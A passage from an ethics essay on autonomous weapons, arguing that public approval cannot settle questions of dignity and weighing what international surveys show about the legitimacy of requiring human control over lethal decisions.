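Even if everyone, after careful thought, rejected these weapons regardless of their accuracy, this wouldn't prove that the munition violated the sentry's dignity. If dignity limits how others may treat a person whatever the benefit, it also limits what a majority may approve. Crowds once enjoyed public executions, but that didn't make the executions respectful. A majority can also wrongly condemn something harmless because it is unfamiliar. If approval settled the matter, the same weapon might violate a person's dignity in Britain but not in Taiwan.

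Public attitudes matter more directly to Sparrow's argument from convention, which assumes that most people already see killing by robot as treating the victim like vermin. A survey can test this assumption, and the finding that 71% of Americans saw no difference in dignity is evidence against it. But respondents compared only two kinds of drone and might have answered differently about a robot and a soldier.

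Polls are better evidence of whether the people who live under a rule would see it as legitimate. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) studies legitimacy in this sense, through public attitudes. In all nine countries, respondents agreed on average that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. A government that required such control could reasonably claim that the rule reflected a widely shared principle. It couldn't claim the same support for banning software that suggests targets, because respondents in every country rated such software above the middle of the scale.

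That legitimacy might not last. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that restrictions may be hard to sustain if autonomous weapons become better than humans at telling civilians from combatants. Respondents in these surveys were also mostly thinking about weapons that other people would face. Jungherr and colleagues didn't survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and people living within range of enemy drones may judge a rule differently because they either fear the weapons more or want their own army to have them.
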